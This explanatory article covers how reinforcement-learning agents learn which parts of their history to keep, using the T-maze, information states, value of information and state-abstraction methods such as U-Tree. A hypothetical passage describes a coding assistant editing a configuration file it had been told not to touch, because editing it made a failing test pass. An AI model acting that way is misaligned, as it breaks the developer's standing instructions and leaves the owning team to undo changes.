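# How an AI agent learns which parts of its interaction history matter for its decisions

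## The agent, its history and its reward

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and observes the result. Its interaction history is the full ordered record of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. If the agent runs for long, this record becomes too large for it to store or search, and most of it is irrelevant to what the agent should do next. Working out which parts matter is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to behave from numerical rewards. It has become a practical problem with agents built on language models, which may work with the same person for weeks.

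### The loop of observation, action and reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and everything outside it is the environment. They draw the line by control: whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors are part of the environment, and so is the computation of its reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is always a single number, and chooses an action, and the environment responds with the next observation and the next reward. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, writes the history at step $t$ as a string:

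$$h_t = o_1 r_1 a_1 \; o_2 r_2 a_2 \; \dots \; o_{t-1} r_{t-1} a_{t-1} \; o_t r_t$$

Here $o$ stands for an observation, $r$ for a reward and $a$ for an action.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When it is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, the agent gives distant rewards nearly their full weight. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end. If the interaction does end, as in a board game or a maze, each attempt is called an episode and the return can be the undiscounted sum of rewards.

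A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In principle a policy could take the whole history as its input. In practice it works from something smaller, the agent state, meaning whatever the agent keeps from its history: a number, a vector, a summary or a set of notes. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives the general form of the update,

$$z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, \, o_{t+1}, \, a_t, \, r_{t+1})$$

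where $z$ is the agent state and $\phi$ the update rule. The agent computes the new state from the old one and the latest events, without going back to the original record. Anything that $\phi$ drops is gone for good.

An agent can safely drop the rest of its history if the state it keeps has the Markov property. A state has this property when, given the state and the agent's action, earlier events add nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Hutter gives several examples. In chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, the position on the board is enough. In classical physics, the locations of objects at two consecutive moments are enough, because they determine the objects' velocities. In a clinical trial whose treatments have fixed but unknown success rates, a count of the outcomes is enough, because their order is irrelevant.

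A single observation often cannot serve as such a state, because two situations that look identical require different actions. The environment is then partially observable, and the problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent never sees the true state directly. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best action then depends on the whole history, or equivalently on the probability of each possible hidden state given that history. Calculating those probabilities exactly takes too much computation in most practical tasks, so current methods learn a summary of the history instead.

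### The T-maze

Researchers have long studied this problem with a small task in which an agent moves along a corridor to a junction, where it must turn in the direction indicated by a signal at the start. Bakker used this task in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) to test a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. His agent starts at the closed end of the corridor, where it sees a three-bit "road sign" of either 011 or 110. One means that the goal is north of the junction, and the other means that it is south. The agent then observes 101 in every other corridor cell and 010 at the junction. It can move north, east, south or west. A correct turn at the junction earns a reward of 4, while a wrong turn or standing still earns −0.1. Either turn ends the episode, and the next one begins with the goal placed north or south at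 random.

At the junction, the agent observes 010 regardless of where the goal is. A policy that uses only the current observation has to guess and collects an average reward of 1.95, while an agent that remembered the sign would collect 4. Only that early sign indicates where the goal is, since the corridor observations contain no information about it. Bakker also ran a noisy version in which two of the three corridor readings were random numbers between 0 and 1. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) uses a similar design, in which the clue appears only in the first observation, every observation includes a random channel, and the only reward, 1 or 0, comes at the end.

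The discount factor has a large effect here. Bakker set it to 0.98 and tried corridors of 5 to 70 steps. With that discount factor, the reward of 4 at the end of the longest corridor is worth about 0.97 to an agent at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth about 0.0025, less than the penalty for standing still for one moment.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) built two versions of the maze to separate the difficulty of remembering the sign from that of learning to go and read it. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign and receives a small penalty whenever it fails to keep pace down the corridor. This makes walking easy to learn, so remembering the sign is the only hard part. An agent with memory can achieve an expected return of 1.0, while the best agent without memory achieves 0.5. In the active version, the sign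 is one step to the left of the start, away from the goal. The agent has to step back to read it and gets no immediate reward for doing so. The benefit comes only at the junction, possibly hundreds of steps later, so the agent must also learn that reading the sign helps it earn that later reward.

An obvious remedy is to give the agent a window on its most recent steps, but Bakker objects that the agent cannot use anything that has fallen out of the window. *Decision Titan* (2026) tests this limit in a tiny experiment. It compares two models with five-step windows in a maze where the decision depends on a signal six steps back, one step beyond the window. A standard decision transformer, a model that learns to choose actions from recorded episodes, fails, while the same kind of model with an added long-term memory solves the task.

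### Why the raw history is unusable

If the agent kept its entire history, it would not risk losing the sign. Defining the state as the entire history so far always satisfies the Markov property, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes. But according to *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the list of observations then grows without limit and the number of possible agent states grows exponentially. Eventually it becomes difficult even to specify an action for each state.

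A small count makes the point. Take an environment with two possible observations and four possible actions, which is simpler than Bakker's maze. Each step adds one of 2 × 4 = 8 combinations to the history, so ten steps allow

$$8^{10} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

different histories, before counting rewards. An agent that went through one of them every second would need 34 years to see each of them once. Twenty steps allow about $10^{18}$.

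These figures are upper limits, because the rules of a given environment exclude many combinations. In Bakker's noise-free maze, the sign and the agent's own moves determine every later observation, which leaves $2 \times 4^{10}$, or about 2.1 million, histories of ten steps. Adding noise through a random channel with three possible values multiplies that count by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. But in a corridor that takes ten steps to walk, the agent only has reason to distinguish 22 situations, one for each combination of eleven positions and two possible signs.

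The size of the number matters because learning from experience depends on repetition. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it under its policy. Sutton and Barto describe the simplest way to estimate this value, which is to average the returns that followed each visit to the state. The average converges to the true value as the number of visits grows without bound. But if the state is the whole history, the agent never visits a state twice, because each step makes the history longer. As Hutter (2014) writes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, "no history ever repeats". The lack of repetition rules out any method that counts how often the agent has been in a given state.

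His statement is strictly true of one unbroken interaction. In a task that restarts, such as the T-maze, two episodes can produce the same short history. Bakker reports that his agents' histories were nearly uniform once they had learned to walk straight to the junction. Before that they wandered, and their histories varied most when they had the most to learn. With real-valued noise in the corridor, even two straight walks would produce different histories.

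Hutter wrote in 2009 that the complete history is always a sufficient summary but "not very useful", because it is hard or impossible to learn how the environment's behaviour depends on everything that has ever happened. To learn anything, an agent must treat some different histories as the same.

### The same loop in a language-model agent

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that runs the tool calls the model writes and feeds the results back to it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, call this software the harness. In reinforcement learning terms, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a policy in a partially observable process, and contrasts this with the more usual training, which often scores each response separately. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with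 Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, reasons in text before each action, and receives one reward at the end if it completed the task.

| Term | T-maze | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the three-bit reading of a cell | a user's message, a file, the output of a tool |
| Action | a move in one of four directions | a message, a tool call, a piece of code |
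| Step | one move | one turn: the model's message or tool call, and the response to it |
| Episode | one trip to the junction | one rollout: a complete attempt at a task |
| Reward | 4 or −0.1 at the junction | in training, often one score for the final outcome |
| Agent state | whatever the agent retains of the sign | the text in front of the model, plus any notes it can look up |

The last row needs some explanation. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Unless someone retrains the model, it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Earlier turns affect its next action only if the harness puts them, or some trace of them, back into the window.

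When a long task has nearly filled the window, the harness can replace the accumulated text with a shorter summary, from which the agent continues. This is called compaction, and it is an update rule of the kind that $\phi$ stood for above, with the same consequence for whatever the summary omits. Agents can also write notes to a file or database outside the window and read them back later. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists memory, along with planning and tool use, among the abilities that reinforcement learning can train. In many systems, though, a fixed part of the harness, not the model, determines what the model sees.

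Chen and colleagues define a session as a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. They distinguish it from an episode because one task may run over several sessions and one session may contain several tasks. They also distinguish a long context window from long-term memory. A model with a very large window has no meaningful long-term memory if it starts every session with nothing from earlier ones. An agent with a small window can still complete a long task if its harness summarises aggressively, though this risks introducing errors.

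### A file to leave alone

In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant works with one developer on one project. On Monday she tells it not to edit a configuration file because another team maintains it. The assistant complies, the session ends, and over the next few days they work through several hundred turns on other things. On Friday she opens a new session and asks the assistant to fix a failing test. The quickest fix is to edit that configuration file, so the assistant does, and the test passes. An hour later she undoes the edit without comment.

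Monday's instruction is like the road sign, Friday's choice of which file to edit is like the junction, and the turns in between are like the corridor. This case is harder than the maze, partly because the instruction was one sentence among thousands and nothing marked it as important. By Friday it may no longer exist in any form the assistant can read, either because a compaction left it out or because nobody wrote it down before the session closed. The assistant also receives no numerical reward at the end, and the only result is that an edit has disappeared.

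The first difficulty is deciding what to keep, since the assistant cannot keep everything. On Monday it has to retain the instruction without knowing whether the file will come up again.

It can also be unclear what earned the reward. Suppose the undo counts as a bad result. The blame could fall on Friday's edit, on a failure to check for standing instructions before making it, or on a failure to write a note four days earlier. Dividing the blame among these is the problem of credit assignment, and the undo alone does not show how to do it.

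The reward is also unclear. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. If the assistant's reward is a passing test, Friday's edit was a complete success. If its reward is the developer's approval, the only evidence is that she undid the edit without comment. She may have done so because the assistant broke a rule, because the fix was poor, or because she had changed her mind about something else.

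## What it means for part of a history to matter

The differences between histories that an agent can safely ignore depend on what it uses its state for. A flickering lamp may help it predict what it will see next but have no effect on its reward. Another fact may change how much reward it should expect without changing what it should do. Researchers have defined relevance in several ways, and some definitions let an agent discard far more information than others.

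### Four senses of relevance

Take a history $h$, and write $h_{\setminus f}$ for the same history with a feature $f$ erased. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the best return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The feature can matter in four senses:

- It helps predict the next observation: $P(o_{t+1} \mid h, a)$ differs from $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_{\setminus f}, a)$.
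- It helps predict the next reward or the agent's own next state.
- It changes the best achievable value, $Q^*(h,a)$, of at least one action.
- It changes the best action, the one with the highest $Q^*$.

The list runs from the most demanding sense to the least. If rewards count as observations, an agent state that predicts every observation and that the agent can update step by step also preserves everything further down the list, but a state that preserves only the best action may preserve nothing else on it.

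Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, give exact conditions for predicting reward and the agent's own next state. They call $z$ an information state if it predicts both as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t]$$

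$$P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

An agent that plans with such a state $z$ does as well as one that plans with its whole history. The proof works backwards from the last step, where only one reward remains and $z$ predicts it. One step earlier, the return consists of the next reward and the value of the next state, and $z$ predicts both. The same argument applies to each earlier step.

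The T-maze shows why an agent needs the condition on the next state. In the corridor, the next reward is the same whichever way the sign pointed, so an agent could forget the sign there and still predict it perfectly. But the agent could not predict whether its next state would be "junction, goal north" or "junction, goal south", and at the junction it would have to guess which way to turn.

An information state can be very small. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that can run, inspect, repair or replace a machine whose wear it cannot directly observe. However long the history is, the agent needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. It can use these two facts without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

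The senses based on value and action let an agent discard more of its history. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier methods of merging states into five classes, according to what the merged states have in common. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task whose state has the Markov property. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each class guarantees for planning, where the agent knows the rules of its environment, and for Q-learning, where it does not. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it after every step.

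| Merged states share | Planning finds an optimal policy | Q-learning finds an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| the best achievable value of every action | yes | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| the best action only | not always | not always |

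Walsh and colleagues place Andrew McCallum's "utile distinctions" in the class that preserves the best action and its value. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) proposes that an agent should split a state in two only when the split helps it predict utility, meaning future reward. The agent would then build only as much memory as the task needs, which may be far less than it would need to model everything it can perceive. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) applies the same principle in a later method, Utile Suffix Memory.

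### The T-maze with a flickering light

A modified version of Bakker's maze shows how the senses of "matter" differ. The corridor has a lamp that switches between on and off with probability 0.1 at each step. The sign at the start shows the size of the prize as well as its direction. The prize is 4 in half of the episodes and 8 in the other half, and a wrong turn still gives a reward of −0.1.

| Feature | Predicts observations | Predicts reward or next state | Changes a value | Changes the best action |
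|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest state of the lamp | yes | no | no | no |
| Size of the prize | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Direction of the prize | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that keeps the lamp's latest state can predict the next one correctly 90% of the time, against 50% without it, but this does not increase its reward. An agent trained to predict everything it sees would still use memory to track the lamp. Subramanian and colleagues use a case of the same form, in which one part of the environment changes independently of the part that determines reward, to show that an information state need not predict observations.

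Hutter constructs a process that, unlike the maze, has a feature that helps predict reward without changing any value. One situation in this process gives an immediate reward of 1/6 and then leads to a good or a poor situation with equal probability. Another gives no immediate reward but always leads to a good situation. With a discount factor of 0.5, both have a value of 2/3, so an agent that uses only values can merge them, although their rewards and consequences differ.

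Walsh and colleagues separate the last two senses further in a grid world where the agent tracks its position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter at a fixed cost. Neither brings the agent closer to the goal. The colour matters only if the agent has to know the value of every action, including one it should never take, and the counter does not matter even then. With $d$ possible colours and $d$ counter values, dropping the counter reduces the number of states from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$. Dropping the colour as well makes the number of states independent of $d$.

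### The value of a piece of information

A yes-or-no test of relevance cannot show how much a feature is worth. The value of information can, by comparing the best expected return with the feature and without it:

$$\text{VoI}(f) = \max_{\pi \text{ using } h} \mathbb{E}[G] \; - \max_{\pi \text{ using } h_{\setminus f}} \mathbb{E}[G]$$

If the feature bears on a single decision, this becomes

$$\text{VoI}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q^*(h,a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q^*(h,a) \mid h_{\setminus f}\big]\Big]$$

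Without the feature, the agent cannot tell some cases apart, so it has to pick the action that is best on average over those cases instead of the best action for each one.

In Bakker's original maze, knowing the direction raises the average reward from 1.95 to 4, so the direction is worth 2.05. If the sign were right only 80% of the time, an agent that followed it would earn 3.18 on average, and the sign would be worth 1.23. Knowing about the lamp doesn't raise the average reward, so the lamp is worth 0.

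Knowing the size of the prize is also worth 0, although the size affects how much the agent earns. An agent that knows the direction earns 6 on average whether or not it knows the size. If the agent can also leave the maze for a guaranteed reward of 5, knowing the size is worth 0.5, because its best choice then depends on the size. An agent that knows the size leaves when the prize is 4 and stays when it is 8, for an average of 6.5. An agent that doesn't know the size does best by always staying, for an average of 6.

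The value of remembering information also falls if the agent can recover it another way. Suppose every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 and the agent has forgotten the sign at the end of a ten-step corridor. Going back to reread it and returning takes twenty steps, which reduces the reward by 1. Remembering the sign is then worth 1 instead of 2.05, so the agent should give up at most 1 unit of reward to store it.

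A feature of the history is relevant if losing it would lower the reward the agent can obtain, which means its value of information is greater than zero.

### Signals that matter only together

Under this definition, whether part of a history matters depends on what else the agent keeps. For example, two lights at the start of the corridor could replace the road sign, each on or off with equal probability and independent of the other. The goal is north if exactly one light is on and south otherwise, a rule called exclusive or.

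| What the agent remembers | Chance of a correct turn | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| neither light | 50% | 1.95 |
| the first light only | 50% | 1.95 |
| the second light only | 50% | 1.95 |
| both lights | 100% | 4 |

If the agent remembers neither light, adding one to its memory gains nothing. If it remembers both, removing either one loses 2.05. A method that adds features to memory one at a time, and keeps a feature only if it helps immediately, would reject both lights.

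Starting with all the features and removing one at a time solves this problem but creates another. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, point out that if a relevant variable appears twice, the agent can drop either copy without loss but not both. An agent that tested each copy separately, found each unnecessary, and then discarded both would lose the information.

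A complete test would have to cover combinations of variables, and twenty variables have 1,048,576 subsets. Jong and Stone reduce the number of tests by using the fact that if an agent can ignore a set of variables, it can also ignore any part of that set. They test single variables first and test a larger set only if the agent can ignore each of its smaller parts. The agent can ignore either of the duplicate variables but not both, so it keeps one. It keeps both lights because it can't ignore either one.

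Two parts of a history may matter only in combination. For example, a developer might tell a coding assistant on Monday not to edit files belonging to another team, then mention in passing on Wednesday which file that team owns. The assistant needs both remarks to know that it must not edit that file. If it summarises Monday's session before Wednesday, it has to judge whether the first remark matters without having seen the second.

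### When the reward changes

Relevance also depends on the reward. Suppose that tomorrow the agent receives a reward of 4 for turning north if the lamp was on when it entered the corridor, or for turning south if the lamp was off. Remembering the lamp's initial state is worth nothing today but would be worth 2.05 tomorrow. If the agent assigned this change a probability of 10%, remembering that state would be worth about 0.2 on average.

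Keeping everything that predicts observations would not be enough here. The lamp's next state depends only on its latest one, so a perfect predictor of the lamp doesn't need the initial state. After ten steps, the latest state matches the initial one only about 55% of the time, and an agent that relied on the latest state would earn about 2.17 instead of 4. Keeping what predicts observations would still be enough if a new reward depended on what the agent will see later, but not if it depended on something the agent saw long ago.

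An agent can prepare for new rewards if it has some idea of which ones to expect. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of tasks first and keeping every feature that mattered in at least one of them. With a large sample, an agent that keeps the best action and its value can then plan optimally in new tasks from the same source. They note that the agent may lack a feature it needs if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops a related guarantee, also with respect to a distribution of tasks. Neither guarantee covers tasks from outside the distribution.

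A feature can also become relevant partway through a task. In the taxi problem that Jong and Stone use, an agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to their destination. The destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. Jong and Stone detected this by running Q-learning 25 times and applying a statistical test to the results. The agent can safely ignore the destination before pick-up because it remains visible throughout. If the passenger had announced it only once, before pick-up, the agent would have had to remember it before it affected any action.

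### Why knowing the best action is not enough to learn it

An agent that remembers as little as possible would keep only the differences between histories that change its best action. The resulting state can represent an optimal policy, but the agent may be unable to learn that policy. Jong and Stone credit this observation to McCallum and illustrate it with a small task.

At the start, the agent chooses between two doors. The first gives no immediate reward and leads to a room where the agent can get a reward of 3. The second gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a room where the agent can get at most 1 more. The first door is better because its total is 3, compared with 2 for the second. The same action is best in both rooms, so an agent that only needs to choose the best action once inside doesn't need to tell the rooms apart.

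Once it merges them, however, it has a single estimate, $v$, for what follows either door. The first door appears to be worth $0 + v$ and the second $1 + v$, so the agent learns to choose the second. The difference between the rooms did not affect what to do inside them, but it was the only evidence about which door to take.

Hutter gives another example, in which the agent's behaviour distorts what it learns. The environment has two states and two actions, and only the immediate reward counts. Action $\alpha$ earns 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second, and always leads to the first state. Action $\beta$ earns 0 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and leads to either with equal probability. In both states $\alpha$ is better. But an agent that merges the two states and keeps choosing $\alpha$ stays in the first state and earns 1/6 each time. If it keeps choosing $\beta$, it spends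 half its time in the second state and earns 1/4 on average, so it concludes that $\beta$ is better. Hutter reports that this example works for any discount factor below 2/5, and that other examples cover the rest of the range.

Preserving the value of the best action, as well as the action itself, removes the problem because the two rooms, worth 3 and 1, then remain separate. Walsh and colleagues also mention searching among whole policies instead of estimating the value of each state. An agent that tried each policy from start to finish would find that the one beginning with the first door earns more. Jong and Stone instead let the agent ignore variables only while it follows a temporary subroutine, which it can choose or decline like any other action. If ignoring the variables leads to poor results, the agent learns not to use the subroutine there.

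The value of information therefore has to include its effect on the agent's learning as well as on its final behaviour. An agent that already has the optimal policy gains nothing from knowing which room it is in, but an agent that is still choosing between the doors by estimating their values gains 1.

### When the agent state is only nearly sufficient

Outside small examples, two histories rarely have exactly the same consequences. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact methods have nothing to merge in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. The practical question is how much reward an agent can lose by merging situations that are only similar.

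Subramanian and colleagues answer this for an approximate information state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in its prediction of the next reward, and $\delta$ the largest error in its prediction of its own next value. If $n$ steps remain and these errors are the same at every step, an agent that plans with the approximate state loses at most

$$2\,\big[\,n\varepsilon + (n-1)\,\rho\,\delta\,\big]$$

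compared with one that uses its whole history. The factor $\rho$ converts an error about the next state into an error about value. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, $\rho$ is half the distance between the highest and lowest values that the agent estimates.

In a maze where these values lie between 0 and 4, $\rho$ is 2. If both errors are 0.01 and ten steps remain, the agent loses at most 0.56. With seventy steps, the limit is 4.16, more than the whole prize. The errors add up over time, so the guarantee may be useful for a short task but not for a long one.

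The agent's actual loss can still equal the limit. Suppose an agent has forgotten the road sign and has one decision left, at the junction. It predicts a reward of 1.95 for either turn, but the true rewards are 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. Its error is 2.05, so the formula gives a maximum loss of 4.1. If the agent turns north when the goal is south, it receives −0.1 instead of 4, a loss of exactly 4.1.

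Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the largest errors over all possible histories. This makes the guarantee strong but hard to establish from data, because the average error in training can be low even when the error in a rare situation is large. The instruction about the configuration file could be such a case, because an assistant that forgot it would still predict almost every turn of the week correctly.

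*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for problems without probabilities, where the agent has to prepare for the worst possible outcome. The paper calls its reinforcement learning example a toy problem and leaves open which neural networks and learning algorithms would produce good approximate states in realistic problems.

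Hutter's result starts from value instead of prediction. He merges two histories if their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, even if what follows them is completely different. The merged states need not have the Markov property. He builds an artificial Markov decision process from them by averaging over the histories in each state, and shows that its best policy, applied to the original problem, loses at most

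$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Rewards in his setting lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a bound of 200, although the agent cannot earn more than 100. As with the approximate information state, small errors can lead to large losses when the horizon is long.

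The result also limits how many states an agent needs. If it can tolerate a loss of $\varepsilon'$ and has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

states are enough for any environment, however complicated, and for histories of any length. Hutter calls this extreme aggregation. The number itself can be enormous: with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1, it is $3000^4$, or about 81 trillion. It grows exponentially with the number of actions, which makes it useless as a guide for a language-model agent that can write any message it likes. Hutter suggests that merging histories with the same best action and similar values for that action might need far fewer states, but he could not prove that the loss would remain small. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the theory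 and examines how to replace one choice among many actions with a sequence of binary choices.

Hutter acknowledges that merging histories by their $Q^*$ values is circular, because an agent must know those values to do it, and an agent that knew them would already know what to do. He argues that the result is useful to an agent that searches a large set of possible summaries, because the agent doesn't have to reject a summary just because it lacks the Markov property.

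An agent with limited memory must also keep information that will matter only for later decisions. Hutter's method computes each state from the entire history, so it can merge histories with different signs in the corridor of the T-maze, where their values are the same, and separate them again at the junction. An agent that updates its state step by step cannot consult the earlier history to recover what it has dropped. The instruction about the configuration file affects none of the coding assistant's decisions between Monday and Friday, so if the assistant kept only what mattered for its current decision, it would have dropped the instruction by Tuesday.

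## Learning a compact state from the history

An agent has to learn a good state and correct values using only its own history. The earliest methods start with a very coarse state and refine it wherever the history shows that a distinction affects reward. Later methods score complete summaries of the history, train a neural network to produce the summary, or check which questions the agent can answer from the summary.

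### Splitting a state when returns differ

*Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential Tasks* (1996) presents U-Tree, an algorithm that applies McCallum's idea of utile distinctions to observations with several parts. The agent stores every step of its experience in order and sorts these steps, called instances, with a decision tree. Each branching point checks one feature at one moment, such as a sensor reading two steps ago or the agent's last action. The agent starts at the root and follows the branches that match its recent history until it reaches a leaf. This leaf is the current agent state and holds an estimate of each action's value.

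At first the tree is a single leaf, so the agent treats all histories alike. McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, describes how it grows:

1. The agent adds trial branches, called a fringe, below a leaf.
2. It sorts the leaf's instances into these branches and estimates the discounted future reward for each instance.
3. It compares the branches with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and how often chance alone would produce one that large.
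4. If the difference is significant, the trial branches become permanent and the agent extends the fringe below them.

Suppose the agent in the T-maze has turned north at the junction eight times, four times after each sign. The returns were all 4 after one sign and all −0.1 after the other. Only 2 of the 70 ways to divide these eight returns into two groups of four separate them this cleanly, so the probability of such a split would be about 3% if the sign made no difference. An agent that tests at the 5% level would therefore split the state. With three returns in each group, the probability would be 10%, and the agent would need more data before splitting. The test detects any difference between distributions, so the agent may also split a state over a feature that makes rewards more variable without changing their average.

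The fringe can be more than one level deep, which lets the agent find features that matter only together, such as the two lights whose combination shows where the goal is. A deeper fringe requires more tests. With eight sensor readings and one action at each of three steps, there are 27 single features but 351 pairs.

McCallum tried U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway with faster and slower trucks. The agent steered but could not change its speed, and it could look at only one place at a time. Its five actions were looking ahead in one of three lanes, looking back, and moving into the lane it was looking at. Scraping past a slow truck gave a reward of −10, each step with a truck honking behind gave −1, and any other step gave 0.1. There were more than 2,500 possible observations, and in some situations the agent needed to remember three steps. A fixed three-step window could therefore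 have required $2{,}500^3$, or about 15.6 billion, states. U-Tree used 143 states, and the agent drove better than a policy an expert had written by hand in two hours.

A test on returns only works if the returns differ, and many tasks give almost no reward until the end. An agent that picks among the four moves at random takes 220 steps on average to reach the junction of a ten-step T-maze, and 9,940 steps in a seventy-step maze. The agent therefore gets very few results to compare. The sign also lies a different number of steps back each time, so no feature of the form "the observation ten steps ago" reliably captures it.

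Bakker adds that U-Tree starts with no memory and extends it one step at a time. This works when recent events partly predict the reward and earlier events account for the rest. In the T-maze, recent events don't help predict the reward, so the agent has no reason to extend its memory further back. The tree can also use only a finite list of past features, which limits how far back its memory can reach.

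Rewards along the way can help even if they are unrelated to the missing feature. With Bakker's penalty for standing still, the agent learns to walk straight down the corridor. It then always sees the sign the same number of steps before the junction, and it reaches the junction often enough to compare results.

### Scoring a whole map by its code length

U-Tree decides on one split at a time. Hutter proposed scoring a complete map $\Phi$ from histories to states, using the principle that a good model of some data allows a shorter description of it. If a sequence of $n$ symbols contains each of $m$ possible symbols $n_1, \dots, n_m$ times, its code length in bits is

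$$\mathrm{CL}(n_1,\dots,n_m) = n\,H\!\left(\frac{n_1}{n},\dots,\frac{n_m}{n}\right) + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to record the symbols. $H$ is the entropy of their frequencies, which measures how unpredictable the symbols are on average. $H$ is zero if every symbol is the same and one bit per symbol if the symbols record flips of a fair coin. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the frequencies.

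The cost of a map adds up the code lengths of the states it produces, of the rewards given those states, and of the map itself:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi \mid h) = \mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$$

To compute the state code, the agent groups its record by state and action and codes the states that came next in each group. It codes rewards the same way, but groups them by state, action and next state. The formula has no term for observations, so a map does not have to predict everything the agent sees.

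Hutter explains the need for both codes with two extreme maps. A map with only one state has a state code of length zero, but it loses any pattern in the rewards, so the reward code is long. A map that keeps the whole history never repeats a state, so the agent cannot estimate any frequencies.

The T-maze with a single corridor cell is small enough to work through. Each episode has three steps: the sign, the corridor and the junction. The agent walks to the junction, turns north or south at random, and receives the reward together with the next episode's sign. Suppose the record covers 16 episodes, or 48 steps, and every combination of sign, turn and next sign occurs equally often. One map keeps only the latest observation and has four states. Another also keeps the latest sign and has six states. The calculation ignores $\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$.

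Without the sign, the reward for a turn seems equally likely to be 4 or −0.1. These rewards fall into four groups, one for each combination of turn and next sign, with two 4s and two −0.1s in each. Each group takes 4 bits for its rewards and 2 bits for their frequencies, for a total of 24 bits. Steps before the junction always have a reward of 0 and add 10 bits for frequencies, so the reward code is 34 bits long. Including the sign makes the reward for each turn certain and shortens the reward code to 20 bits, but the additional states lengthen the state code from 40 bits to 66.

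| Record | Map | State code | Reward code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 episodes | latest observation | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| 16 episodes | latest observation and sign | 66 | 20 | 86 |
| 128 episodes | latest observation | 174.5 | 167 | 341.5 |
| 128 episodes | latest observation and sign | 238 | 56 | 294 |

After 16 episodes, the map that omits the sign needs fewer bits in total, even though the agent has to guess at the junction. Omitting the sign adds one bit per episode, while the number of bits needed to describe the additional states grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. The totals are almost equal at 64 episodes, and from then on the map that includes the sign needs fewer bits.

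Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, reduced this delay with two weights. The first multiplies the length of the state code by 0.1 and that of the reward code by 0.9. The second multiplies the length of the part of each code that records frequencies by 0.1. With these weights, the map with the sign already has the shorter total code after 16 episodes, 3.9 versus 17.9. The lower penalty also makes it easier for a map to fit patterns that arose by chance.

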